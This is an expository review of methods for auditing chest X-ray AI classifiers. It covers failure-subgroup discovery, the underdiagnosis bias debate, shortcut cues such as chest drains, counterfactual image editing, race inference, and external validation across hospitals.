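Any image can be broken down into patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies make up the broad light and dark areas, and high frequencies make up the fine detail and noise. The researchers measured how strong each frequency was in each X-ray, averaged over all directions, and grouped images whose curves of strength against frequency had a similar shape. Blurring, noise and a manufacturer's processing software can all change this shape, and hospitals rarely record them in a form evaluators can use.

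They trained networks on Stanford's CheXpert images to detect atelectasis, consolidation and pleural effusion, and tested them on three other collections. For comparison, they made random clusters with the same sizes and the same mix of diseased and healthy images. AUROC varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. The random clusters are a better control than Bissoto and colleagues had, and the result supports the claim that image quality or processing affects performance.

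The most striking result, an AUROC of 0.645 for the worst group on pleural effusion in ChestX-ray14, is less reliable. Subgroups by age, sex and view ranged from 0.824 to 0.863, but the worst group was made by merging every cluster with fewer than ten images. Its members are unusual, but not necessarily in the same way. The merged group had a lower AUROC than the full test set in seven of nine combinations of disease and collection, and a higher one in the other two. On held-out CheXpert images, it was not markedly different from the other clusters.

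Neither visible features nor demographics readily explained the gaps, so a clinician would struggle to name these clusters. A hospital might use the method to flag images unlike those the model usually sees, but it doesn't show what to fix.

### Adding reports and metadata

Clusters are easier to name if the algorithm also uses text. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to radiology reports and the metadata in image files. The extended version converts the metadata into short sentences, computes embeddings for the image, the report and these sentences, and joins the embeddings before clustering. Bhatia founded Aival, a company that audits medical AI.

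To explain a failing cluster, the program compares the cluster's reports and metadata with those of correctly classified images from the same class. It lists the words that are more prominent in the cluster, giving less weight to words that are common everywhere.

The researchers tested this on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using classifiers they had deliberately made faulty. One learned a false link between support devices and the absence of pneumothorax. Another was trained on very few side-on images of enlarged hearts, and a third was trained on frontal images in which 30% of the positive labels were wrong. The table gives the average share of a cluster's top ten images that belonged to the failing subgroup. The first row gives the share among all misclassified images, without clustering.

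| Information used | Spurious cue | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all errors) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Clustering helped most with the rare subgroup and hardly at all with wrong labels. Using all three sources was never the best choice. The 0.91 for metadata is not surprising, because the failing subgroup was defined by view, which the metadata include. An evaluator with that field could simply have compared sensitivity in the two views.

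These figures are also optimistic. The program produced up to five clusters per test, and the researchers reported the one that best matched the subgroup they had planted. In a real audit, nobody knows the failing subgroup in advance, so the evaluator would have to examine every cluster.

The words were more useful than you would expect from the scores. The program consistently listed "tube" and "line" for the classifier that misused support devices, and "lateral" for the one that had seen few side-on images. For the frontal images with wrong labels, it listed "portable", which a radiologist would recognise as a sign of a bedside AP view. Hospitals already have reports for most old X-rays, so adding a word comparison like this to an error audit takes little extra work.

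### Estimating missing metadata

CAPRA, the method in *Beyond Metadata*, addresses a narrower problem, in which the evaluator knows which traits matter but the hospital did not record them. CAPRA estimates traits such as age band, sex and view from the image, then uses a small set of images with real metadata to correct the estimated probabilities. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from having metadata for the first 2% to 5% of images.

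CAPRA worked much better on some kinds of image than others. Its groups matched the recorded trait most closely linked to failure in each collection for 83% of the retinal photographs and 82% of the skin lesions, compared with 28% to 38% for two alternative methods. On chest X-rays, where the trait was AP or PA view, CAPRA's groups matched it in only 70.5% of cases, fewer than either alternative.

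The gaps measured with CAPRA's groups were also the wrong size. In chest X-rays, the reported subgroup gap was 22.5 percentage points with CAPRA's groups and 6.3 with real metadata. For skin lesions, the gap with CAPRA's groups was too small, at 10.8 points instead of 33.4. CAPRA may help an evaluator decide which missing trait to label first, but it can't replace the labels.

Retraining models with CAPRA's groups improved accuracy in the worst subgroup in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was the strongest method on chest X-rays, whose worst-subgroup accuracy was 77.7% without CAPRA and 74.5% with it. According to the paper, the benefit depends on the type of image. CAPRA cannot discover a trait that its developers did not choose to estimate, so it would not have found the chest-drain problem unless drains were already on the list.

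### From a cluster to a named subgroup

Before a hospital can act on a cluster of images, somebody has to describe what the images share, and that description may be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often this happens. They showed 15 computer-science students sets of everyday photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where the model did badly. They then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

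For clusters from Domino, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for another discovery method and 35% for random sets of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random sets was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a cluster were no more likely to be correct. Because the algorithms search for errors, they can pick out the failures from a group on which the model mostly does well. The heavy men and older patients reported by Bissoto and colleagues may be examples.

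People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters. Radiologists might agree more often, because they know X-rays far better than students know a photograph collection, but a single expert's description is still only a hypothesis.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) clustered diseased and healthy chest X-rays separately, using the classifier's features. For atelectasis, they looked at the best and worst clusters and suspected that ECG cables were involved. To test this, they labelled 100 random images from each cluster.

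| | ECG cables in the worst cluster | ECG cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The classifier seems to treat cables as a sign of disease. It does well on sick patients with cables and healthy patients without them, but raises false alarms for healthy patients with cables. The researchers were not radiologists, but cables are fairly easy to see. However, the labelled images came from the same clusters that had suggested the idea, and the researchers did not compare performance on all test images with and without cables.

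For pneumothorax, the researchers tested a specific idea that came from discovery, using drain labels that others had already made. The classifier's AUROC differed between men and women in the ordinary CheXpert test set, but the difference was not significant once the two groups had the same share of drains.

### A procedure for discovery and confirmation

An evaluator can combine these methods as follows. All of the steps use the decision threshold that the hospital plans to use.

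1. **Discover on one part of the data.** Divide the cases into two parts, keeping each patient's recordings together. In the first part, have an expert audit the errors alongside some correctly classified cases. Then run a clustering method, with diseased and healthy cases separate so that each cluster has one type of error. As a control, shuffle the embeddings among cases with the same label and run the clustering again. Any gaps that remain come from the predictions and labels.

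2. **Confirm on the other part.** Assign the new cases to the existing clusters and see whether the gap is still there. If predictions helped to form the clusters, leave them out of this assignment and use only the embeddings, or a cluster of flagged images will "confirm" itself. This step also removes much of the luck involved in picking the worst cluster. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in all 15 clusters, with 20 diseased cases in each. There is still a 74% chance that it will detect 13 or fewer of the 20 in at least one cluster, a measured sensitivity of 65% or less.

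3. **Have a clinician name the group.** Mix images from the failing cluster with others that have the same diagnosis, hide the scores, and ask what distinguishes them. A second clinician should do this independently. The name has to be a definition that someone else could apply to a new image, such as "ECG cables cross the lungs".

4. **Label the trait and measure again.** Label it in every case in the second part, or in a random sample, regardless of cluster or score. Then compare sensitivity and specificity with and without the trait, with confidence intervals and a correction for the number of traits tested. This result, not the one for the cluster, belongs in the subgroup report.

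Suppose a pneumothorax detector finds only 40% of the cases in one cluster, and two radiologists independently say the patients are rotated. The second part of the data has 150 pneumothoraces, 20 of them in rotated patients. The detector finds 13 of those 20 (65%) and 104 of the other 130 (80%). The 15-point gap is much smaller than expected from the cluster, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points. The evaluator should add rotation to the list of subgroups and collect more cases before deciding whether the gap is real.

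When no clinician can name the group, Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending new patients who fall into the cluster to a specialist and keeping its images as a hard test for later versions of the model. This is reasonable if the gap remained after the second step. For a cluster like A5, though, the specialist would mostly be reviewing images that the classifier had flagged, which a radiologist would normally do anyway.

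A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no failing subgroup exists. Domino missed most of the subgroups in its own tests, and rare ones were the hardest to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security, and advise evaluators to keep testing on accurately labelled, representative data.

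## Finding the cause of a gap

After confirming a gap, an evaluator needs to find its cause, because different causes need different remedies. Lowering the threshold can help if a subgroup's scores are too low, but it doesn't correct wrong reference labels, which make the measured gap itself unreliable.

| Possible cause | Expected result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training cases | The gap narrows as the subgroup's share of the training data rises | Retrain with different shares and the same total |
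| Spurious cue | Scores change when only the cue changes | Edit the cue in or out of the image |
| Wrong reference labels | The gap changes when experts correct the labels | Re-read a random sample from each subgroup |
| Different case mix or prevalence | The gap shrinks among comparable patients | Match the test groups |
| Disease that is harder to see | Experts do worse in the subgroup too | Have experts read the same images, with CT or another independent reference |

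Several causes can act at once. A hospital that has bought a finished product can run every test here except retraining, because the others need only the model's scores.

Researchers most often attribute performance gaps to the training data. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, classified 38% of the sources of bias reported in earlier studies under data representation, 21% under algorithm design and 19% under labels. These percentages measure how often each source was reported, not how much of any gap it caused.

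### The underdiagnosis study

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), started the best-known dispute about what causes these gaps. They trained DenseNet-121 networks separately on MIMIC-CXR from Boston (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648 images) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images), and on all three combined.

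Each network predicted a set of diseases and one extra label, "no finding", which means that none of those diseases is present. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for this label:

underdiagnosis rate = images with a disease that the network labels "no finding" / all images with a disease

Programs extracted the disease labels from radiology reports. In the Boston and Stanford data, an image counted as diseased only if the program marked at least one disease as definitely present, so an image whose report mentioned only a "possible pneumonia" counted as healthy. The same threshold, the one with the best overall F1 score, applied to all patients.

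In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with race and insurance data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often even higher for people in two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined data, but in ChestX-ray14 the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. The researchers suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, and note that the hospital that supplied the ChestX-ray14 data admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

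The paper charts the rates for each group. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives a sense of their size. With the same kind of network trained on MIMIC-CXR and the threshold set for an overall rate of 20%, the rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients.

Groups with more false "no finding" labels had fewer false disease labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random noise would have raised both kinds of error. They suspected that the networks had learned from records in which doctors already underdiagnosed the same groups. The networks might also be worsening the underdiagnosis, because the measured rate covers only patients whose disease was recorded in the report, so the networks' misses would add to any the doctors had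 made.

### Three shifts with a similar effect

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences between the groups in the data could produce the same pattern. They describe three:

- **Population shift:** the groups differ in traits such as age.
- **Prevalence shift:** diseases are more common in some groups than in others.
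- **Annotation shift:** similar images get different labels in different groups, for instance because doctors overlook disease more often in one of them.

Under the first two, a single threshold can produce more false "no finding" labels and fewer false disease labels in one group, even if the signs of disease mean the same thing in every group. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A network that has learned that young patients are usually healthier may be more likely to label a sick young patient "no finding". Developers can correct for this by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. Annotation shift is much harder to fix and may require relabelling the images.

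Annotation shift also makes test results misleading. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so their test labels contained the same errors as their training labels. Suppose doctors overlooked disease in 20 of 100 sick patients from one group, and the records list those 20 as "no finding". A network that has learned to repeat the doctors' errors also calls those 20 healthy. Its answers match every label, so its measured underdiagnosis rate is zero. A network that correctly finds disease in all 100 also has a measured rate of zero, but 20 of its correct answers count as false alarms, so it scores worse than the first network.

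Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, in *Nature Medicine*, where the 2021 team answered both. The team's original paper had already argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence is not, because sick patients in the group with less disease are still worse off if the software overlooks them more often. This is a good argument about harm, but it does not identify the cause of the gap. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the harm could be the same whatever the cause, but they object that biased test labels make it hard to tell whether a model is biased at all.

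### Matching the case mix

Suppose a model misses 10% of large pneumothoraces and 40% of small ones, in men and women alike. If 20% of the men's cases and 50% of the women's are small, it misses 16% of cases in men and 25% in women. An evaluator can check whether pneumothorax size explains the gap by resampling the women's cases until 20% are small. The miss rate in women then falls to 16%, the same as in men.

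Glocker and colleagues, a team that includes all three people who wrote the first critique, applied this method to race. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients were about five years younger than White patients on average, and 38% of their images had no finding, compared with 29% for White patients. The researchers drew new test sets from the existing images, with replacement, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence.

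| | White, original | White, matched | Black, original | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick but labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Sick but labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Pleural effusions missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| Pleural effusions missed, CheXpert | 23% | 22% | 29% | 28% |

Matching removed most or all of the racial gap for "no finding" but did not change the gap for pleural effusion. In CheXpert, the AUROC for effusion after matching was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85) than for White patients (0.87). In MIMIC-CXR, it was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90) than for White patients (0.89), so the network misses more effusions in Black patients there mainly because their scores are lower and more often fall below the shared threshold.

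The researchers also tested the CheXpert-trained network on MIMIC-CXR and the MIMIC-CXR-trained network on CheXpert. The gaps hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that the make-up of the test sets was a more likely cause than bias learned in training. But both datasets come from US teaching hospitals and use labels that software extracted from radiology reports, so the two networks could have learned similar biases.

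Changing only the ratio of healthy to sick images cannot change the error rate among the sick, so the improvement after matching probably came from matching age or the mix of diseases. The study does not separate the two. If age is responsible, part of the racial gap is due to age, and young sick patients of every race remain at higher risk of being missed. The matched figures also describe an artificial population. Among the Boston hospital's actual patients, the network would still have missed disease more often in those who were Black.

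The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. In CheXpert, the network correctly labelled 84% of Black patients' healthy images "no finding" before matching (interval 80% to 88%) and 81% after (80% to 82%). Resampling repeats images but adds no patients, so it cannot have made the estimate that much more precise.

Later studies confirm large age gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that rates of missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups in networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. Two of the 2021 authors, Zhang and Ghassemi, also worked on this study. In their 2025 test of the vision-language model CheXzero, Yang and colleagues found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. These results establish that errors are unequal,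 but not that the models learned this from doctors, because both studies measured MIMIC-CXR errors against labels taken from reports.

### Re-reading the labels

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) checked some of those labels. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labelling program had marked "no finding", about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnic group. Only 64.1% of the labels were correct.

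Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but with 200 reports in each combination, the check had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 13 percentage points. Accuracy did differ by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The networks' AUROCs were also lowest in the oldest group. Wrong labels may explain part of that age gap in AUROC, although older patients often have several diseases at once, which makes their reports harder for both programs and radiologists.

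This does not readily explain the 2021 result, in which the youngest patients had the highest underdiagnosis rate in most of the data. If a program often marks sick old people as healthy, a network trained on its labels should miss disease more often in old patients. The check also covered only "no finding" labels, whereas the underdiagnosis rate is calculated from images labelled as diseased. And because the radiologist read the reports without the X-rays, the check could reveal where the program misread a report, but not diseases the original radiologist missed.

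As a further check, Zhang and colleagues compared the network's "no finding" scores with outcomes that do not depend on the report, such as death in hospital and a stay of less than ten days. At the same score, patients of different ages had quite different chances of a short stay. This might reflect faulty labels, but hospitals may also keep older patients longer for other reasons.

To test for annotation shift, an evaluator should have experts read a sample of the images, not just the reports, without seeing the original labels or the model's scores. The sample should include images labeled positive and images labeled negative from each subgroup. If the gap changes when the evaluator recalculates it with the new labels, the original labels contributed to it. If experts disagree with each other more often in one subgroup, the disease may be harder to see in that subgroup.

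### Too few women, or breast tissue in the way?

Two simple explanations for performance gaps between men and women are that the training data contain too few women and that breast tissue hides part of the lungs. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested both on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They trained networks on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% female patients, using one image per patient, and repeated this with ten different splits of the data.

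The balance of men and women in the training data mattered for some diseases but did not explain all the gaps. For pneumothorax, the networks did better on men in ChestX-ray14 even when every training patient was a woman, and better on women in CheXpert whatever the sex ratio of the training data. If anatomy were the main cause, the networks should have done better on the same sex in both datasets.

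To test the breast-tissue explanation more directly, the researchers cropped off the lower two fifths of every image. AUROC fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. Cropping is a crude test because it also removes the bases of the lungs and much of the heart, so the reversal between collections is stronger evidence against the explanation.

They then tested each collection's pneumothorax network on the other collection. The large gap appeared only on ChestX-ray14 test images, whichever collection the network was trained on, so the cause seemed to lie in those images or their labels, possibly in label errors. When the researchers chose a diseased image for each patient who had one, instead of a random image, AUROC rose considerably, especially in ChestX-ray14. They interpret this as a sign that many images labelled healthy are not. However, their method also leaves only people with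 no recorded history of the disease in the healthy group, and these people may be easier to tell apart from the sick.

Differences in treatment may also explain part of the gap between the sexes. When Olesen and colleagues matched the share of chest drains between the sexes in their CheXpert test, no significant gap remained.

Too few training examples may not fully explain a subgroup gap in EEG either. Saab and colleagues closed most of the gap between adults and children by retraining on more detailed labels, without adding data from more children.

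### Editing the image

Comparing patients with and without a drain cannot prove that a model relies on the drain, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Image editing avoids this problem by changing only one thing in an X-ray. Most recent editors use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images step by step.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) erased the pneumothorax and kept the drain. Its editor adds noise to a real X-ray and then rebuilds it, following a text instruction for a normal chest inside an outline of the pneumothorax and restoring the original image inside an outline of the drain at every step. It can adjust the rest of the image slightly to avoid visible edges.

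They used this to test a classifier trained on CANDID-PTX, a collection in which only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such images, and editing produced more than 600. The classifier's accuracy was 93.3% on the real test set but 17.9% on the edited images. None of the edited images was supposed to show a pneumothorax, so the classifier raised a false alarm on about 82% of them.

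Poor editing could also have caused this drop. As a control, the researchers tested a second classifier, which had learned to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so most of the edited images must have looked reasonably normal. This smaller drop could come from some reliance on drains or from traces of pneumothorax that the editor left behind.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edited the shortcut cue in images rather than the disease. Their program, FastDiME, adds or removes pacemakers and drains without hand-drawn outlines. They trained three cardiomegaly classifiers on CheXpert images, varying the share of images of enlarged hearts that also showed a pacemaker.

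| Enlarged hearts with a pacemaker in training | AUROC, test set with the same link | AUROC, balanced test set | Average score change, pacemaker removed | Average score change, pacemaker added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The edits changed the scores most in the classifier whose training data most encouraged reliance on pacemakers. They also changed individual scores in the classifier trained on balanced data, by 0.12 on average, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the changes, and not their direction, might have mistaken this background effect for reliance on pacemakers.

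Edits can also make a model look safer than it is. In the same study, one pneumothorax classifier was trained on data in which every image with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. Its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on a balanced test set, so it clearly relied on drains, yet edits meant to remove them lowered its average score by only 0.04. Many of the drains were probably still partly visible after editing. FastDiME uses a separate detector for the cue, and that detector's score changed by only 0.22 on average for drains, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers.

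The most serious risk is that the editor changes the disease along with the cue. Editors learn from the same hospital data as classifiers, so they can also associate drains with pneumothoraces. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an older editor, which works without outlines, to remove a pneumothorax, it sometimes removed the drain as well. A classifier's score would then fall whether it relied on the pneumothorax or the drain.

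Counterfactual image editing has improved but still sometimes fails. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (October 2026), about 156 of 2,400 requested edits (6.5%) failed the study's combined validity check. All the images came from MIMIC-CXR, and the paper recommends testing at other sites before broader use.

An evaluator should therefore have a radiologist look at a sample of edited images, mixed with real ones, and record whether the disease and the cue are present. Sham edits, which redraw a similar-sized patch of the image without adding or removing anything, also help. If scores change as much after a sham edit as after the removal of a drain, the test gives little evidence about whether the classifier relies on drains.

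### Does a model that can infer race use it?

Networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists apparently cannot do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) tested networks on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data and reported AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks could also predict race from mammograms, CT scans and X-rays of the hand and neck, though usually less accurately.

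Disease classifiers might use race as a spurious cue. A common test is to train a linear probe (a single new layer) to predict race from a disease classifier's features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about race, but the disease classifier may not use it.

Glocker and colleagues showed how little the test proves. They ran it on four networks, using CheXpert images.

| Network that supplied the features | AUROC for White | AUROC for Asian | AUROC for Black |
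|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random settings | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis, but its features predicted race as well as the disease classifiers' features did. Accurate prediction of race from a classifier's features therefore does not show whether the classifier uses race in diagnosis. Poor prediction would be informative, because a classifier cannot use information that its features lack.

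The researchers also looked at the directions in which the disease classifier's features varied most. Patients with and without disease separated clearly along these directions, but racial groups did not. Statistical tests showed some differences between racial groups, including a shift in the pleural effusion scores of Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifier used race, but could not rule out a weak effect.

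The best evidence on the other side comes from Yang and colleagues in 2024, who compared many versions of each classifier. Versions whose features contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in missed disease, with correlations of 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax, and 0.82 for age and "no finding". The foundation model that Glocker and colleagues tested in their other 2023 study fits this pattern. Its features separated patients by sex and race more than the CheXpert network's did, and its gaps were larger.

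Some training choices might increase both the demographic information in a classifier's features and the performance gap, so, as Yang and colleagues recognise, a correlation between the two across versions does not prove that the classifier uses the information. They also retrained classifiers with methods meant to correct such shortcuts, and closed a gap of about 20 points in missed cardiomegaly between the oldest and youngest adults with little loss of AUROC. One successful method removes demographic information from the features, but its success does not show that the information caused the gap, because another method that only gives more weight to whichever group has the larger errors also worked.

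Editing an X-ray to change the patient's apparent race is harder than erasing a drain. Nobody has traced the signs of race to one part of the image, so an editor may have to alter much of it, and a radiologist cannot easily confirm that the disease is unchanged. A hospital checking a product would do better to compare error rates between racial groups and, if there is a gap, match the case mix and re-read a sample of images to check their labels. A classifier can fail Black patients without using race at all, for example if their disease tends to be at an earlier stage when they are X-rayed.

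## Testing at other hospitals and in silent use

Developers usually test a classifier on a random selection of their own cases. The test images then come from the same machines and the same kinds of patients as the training images. The same people or software also labelled both sets, so the test labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, as in the underdiagnosis study. Such a test can show that a model has not simply memorised its training images, but it does not measure how the model will perform on another manufacturer's machine or on an age group that the hospital does not treat.

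Subgroup results from a random split can also depend on conditions specific to one hospital. For example, sensitivity on portable AP views may depend on the one make of portable machine the hospital uses. External validation avoids this by testing a fixed model on data from a hospital or device that supplied no training data.

### A pneumonia detector and the hospitals it could recognise

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early and influential external test, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They used images from Indiana only for testing. The table gives AUROCs for pneumonia.

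| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled images, but no more than 0.805 at either hospital. The pooled figure is higher because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUROC of 0.861. Differing prevalence also raised CLARiTy's combined figure for AP and PA views.

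Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were one clue, but most regions of an image were enough without them. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its ward images without error. The department and the wards used different makes of portable machine, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. So a model that a hospital builds only for its own patients can have the same problem.

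To test whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers built training sets with the same overall prevalence of pneumonia (5%) but varied the prevalence at Mount Sinai and the NIH. When prevalence was equal at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data had only 39 images with pneumonia.

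### Four public collections and a fixed threshold

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2025, shows what happens when a hospital keeps the developer's threshold. The study by Zech and colleagues does not show this, because they reset the threshold in each test set to reach 95% sensitivity. The 2025 study trained seven network designs on each of four public collections, chose thresholds on validation images from the same collection, and applied them unchanged to the other three. It used only PA views and averaged the results over six labels. These are the figures for DenseNet-161, which in three of the four cases was the best design when tested on the collection it was trained on.

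| Trained on | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other three | Specificity, same collection | Specificity, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.550–0.766 | 0.72 | 0.09–0.44 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.879 | 0.478–0.501 | 0.78 | 0.22–0.33 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.921 | 0.516–0.723 | 0.88 | 0.01–0.34 |
| PadChest | 0.944 | 0.578–0.814 | 0.72 | 0.05–0.12 |

Sensitivity on the other collections was always at least 0.86, but only because the networks flagged most images, healthy or not.

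The drops in AUROC are far larger than those in the 2018 study, and some look erratic. When trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 reached 0.880, better than on CheXpert itself, while the closely related ResNeXt101 reached 0.543. An AUROC near 0.5 means that a network ranks patients barely better than chance, which might be due to a mismatch in image processing as well as to different patients. The researchers attribute the drops mainly to the pair of collections rather than the network design, but they used a single random seed throughout, so the result for any one pair could change on retraining.

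The researchers also trained a DenseNet-161 to identify which collection an image came from. It was correct for essentially every image from three collections and 90% of those from CheXpert, where guessing would give 25%. Like the tests for race, this shows that the images contain the information, but it doesn't show that disease classifiers use it. The 2018 experiment with unequal prevalence is better evidence on whether they do.

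The labels in public collections can also be wrong. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 per label in each collection. They agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels overall and with only 20% to 40% of the pneumothorax labels. The sample is small, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. However, when at least one of them rejected a label, the original radiology report usually supported the radiologist (61 of 71 images in MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 in CheXpert), so the labelling program had apparently misread many of the reports. An evaluator who uses a public collection as an external test should therefore have experts relabel the test images first.

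### Designing the external test

The evaluator should freeze the model, the image-processing steps and the threshold before seeing any outside data, and record the version of each. If a hospital wants to adjust the threshold locally, it needs to use separate cases to do so and should report the results before and after the adjustment.

The test sites should differ from the training hospital in ways that matter for the planned use. Suppose a developer trained a pneumothorax detector on adults at a teaching hospital with one make of X-ray machine.

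| Test site | Main difference from the training hospital | What a drop in sensitivity would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital with another make of machine | Equipment | The model depends on the machine or its image processing |
| Hospital with mostly elderly patients | Age range | Age, or diseases common in old age, affects the scores |
| Emergency department of a small hospital | Care setting | The model does worse on untreated or early disease |

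Most real hospitals differ in more than one way, so these interpretations are only starting points. Comparing the same subgroup across sites helps to distinguish a general drop in performance from the effect of a different mix of patients, as with the invented hospitals B and C at the start.

The results should therefore appear for each site and for each subgroup within it, with the number of diseased cases in each. By the earlier sample-size formula, each subgroup at each site needs about 139 diseased cases, so three sites with two subgroups each would need about 834. Random sampling could leave some subgroups with very few cases. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of two commercial chest X-ray products at two large NHS institutions, selected images to cover both sexes, two age bands, inpatients and outpatients, PA and other views, different seasons,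 and visible artefacts.

Subgroup results are necessary even if the model performs equally well at every site. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest drains. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such a cue may generalise well but have little clinical use.

A recent test of a commercial product follows part of this design. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, ran hChestXR at its default threshold on 940 adults imaged on several makes of machine at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. They counted a finding only if CT confirmed it and radiologists could also see it on the X-ray, which makes sensitivity look higher than it would for all disease visible on CT.

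| Finding | Cases at the four hospitals | Sensitivity, lowest to highest | Specificity, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 13, 76, 82, 26 | 69%–91% | 81%–95% |
| Nodule or mass | 12, 47, 24, 8 | 58%–83% | 83%–94% |
| Consolidation | 14, 69, 67, 22 | 43%–86% | 73%–92% |
| Pneumothorax | 0, 17, 1, 3 | 88%–100% | 96%–100% |

Overall sensitivity for pneumothorax was 90% (19 of 21), but 17 of the 21 cases came from one hospital, so the figure mostly reflects performance there. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in pneumothorax sensitivity between hospitals. This cannot be right, because the product missed only two cases, and by chance alone both would come from the hospital with 17 cases about two times in three.

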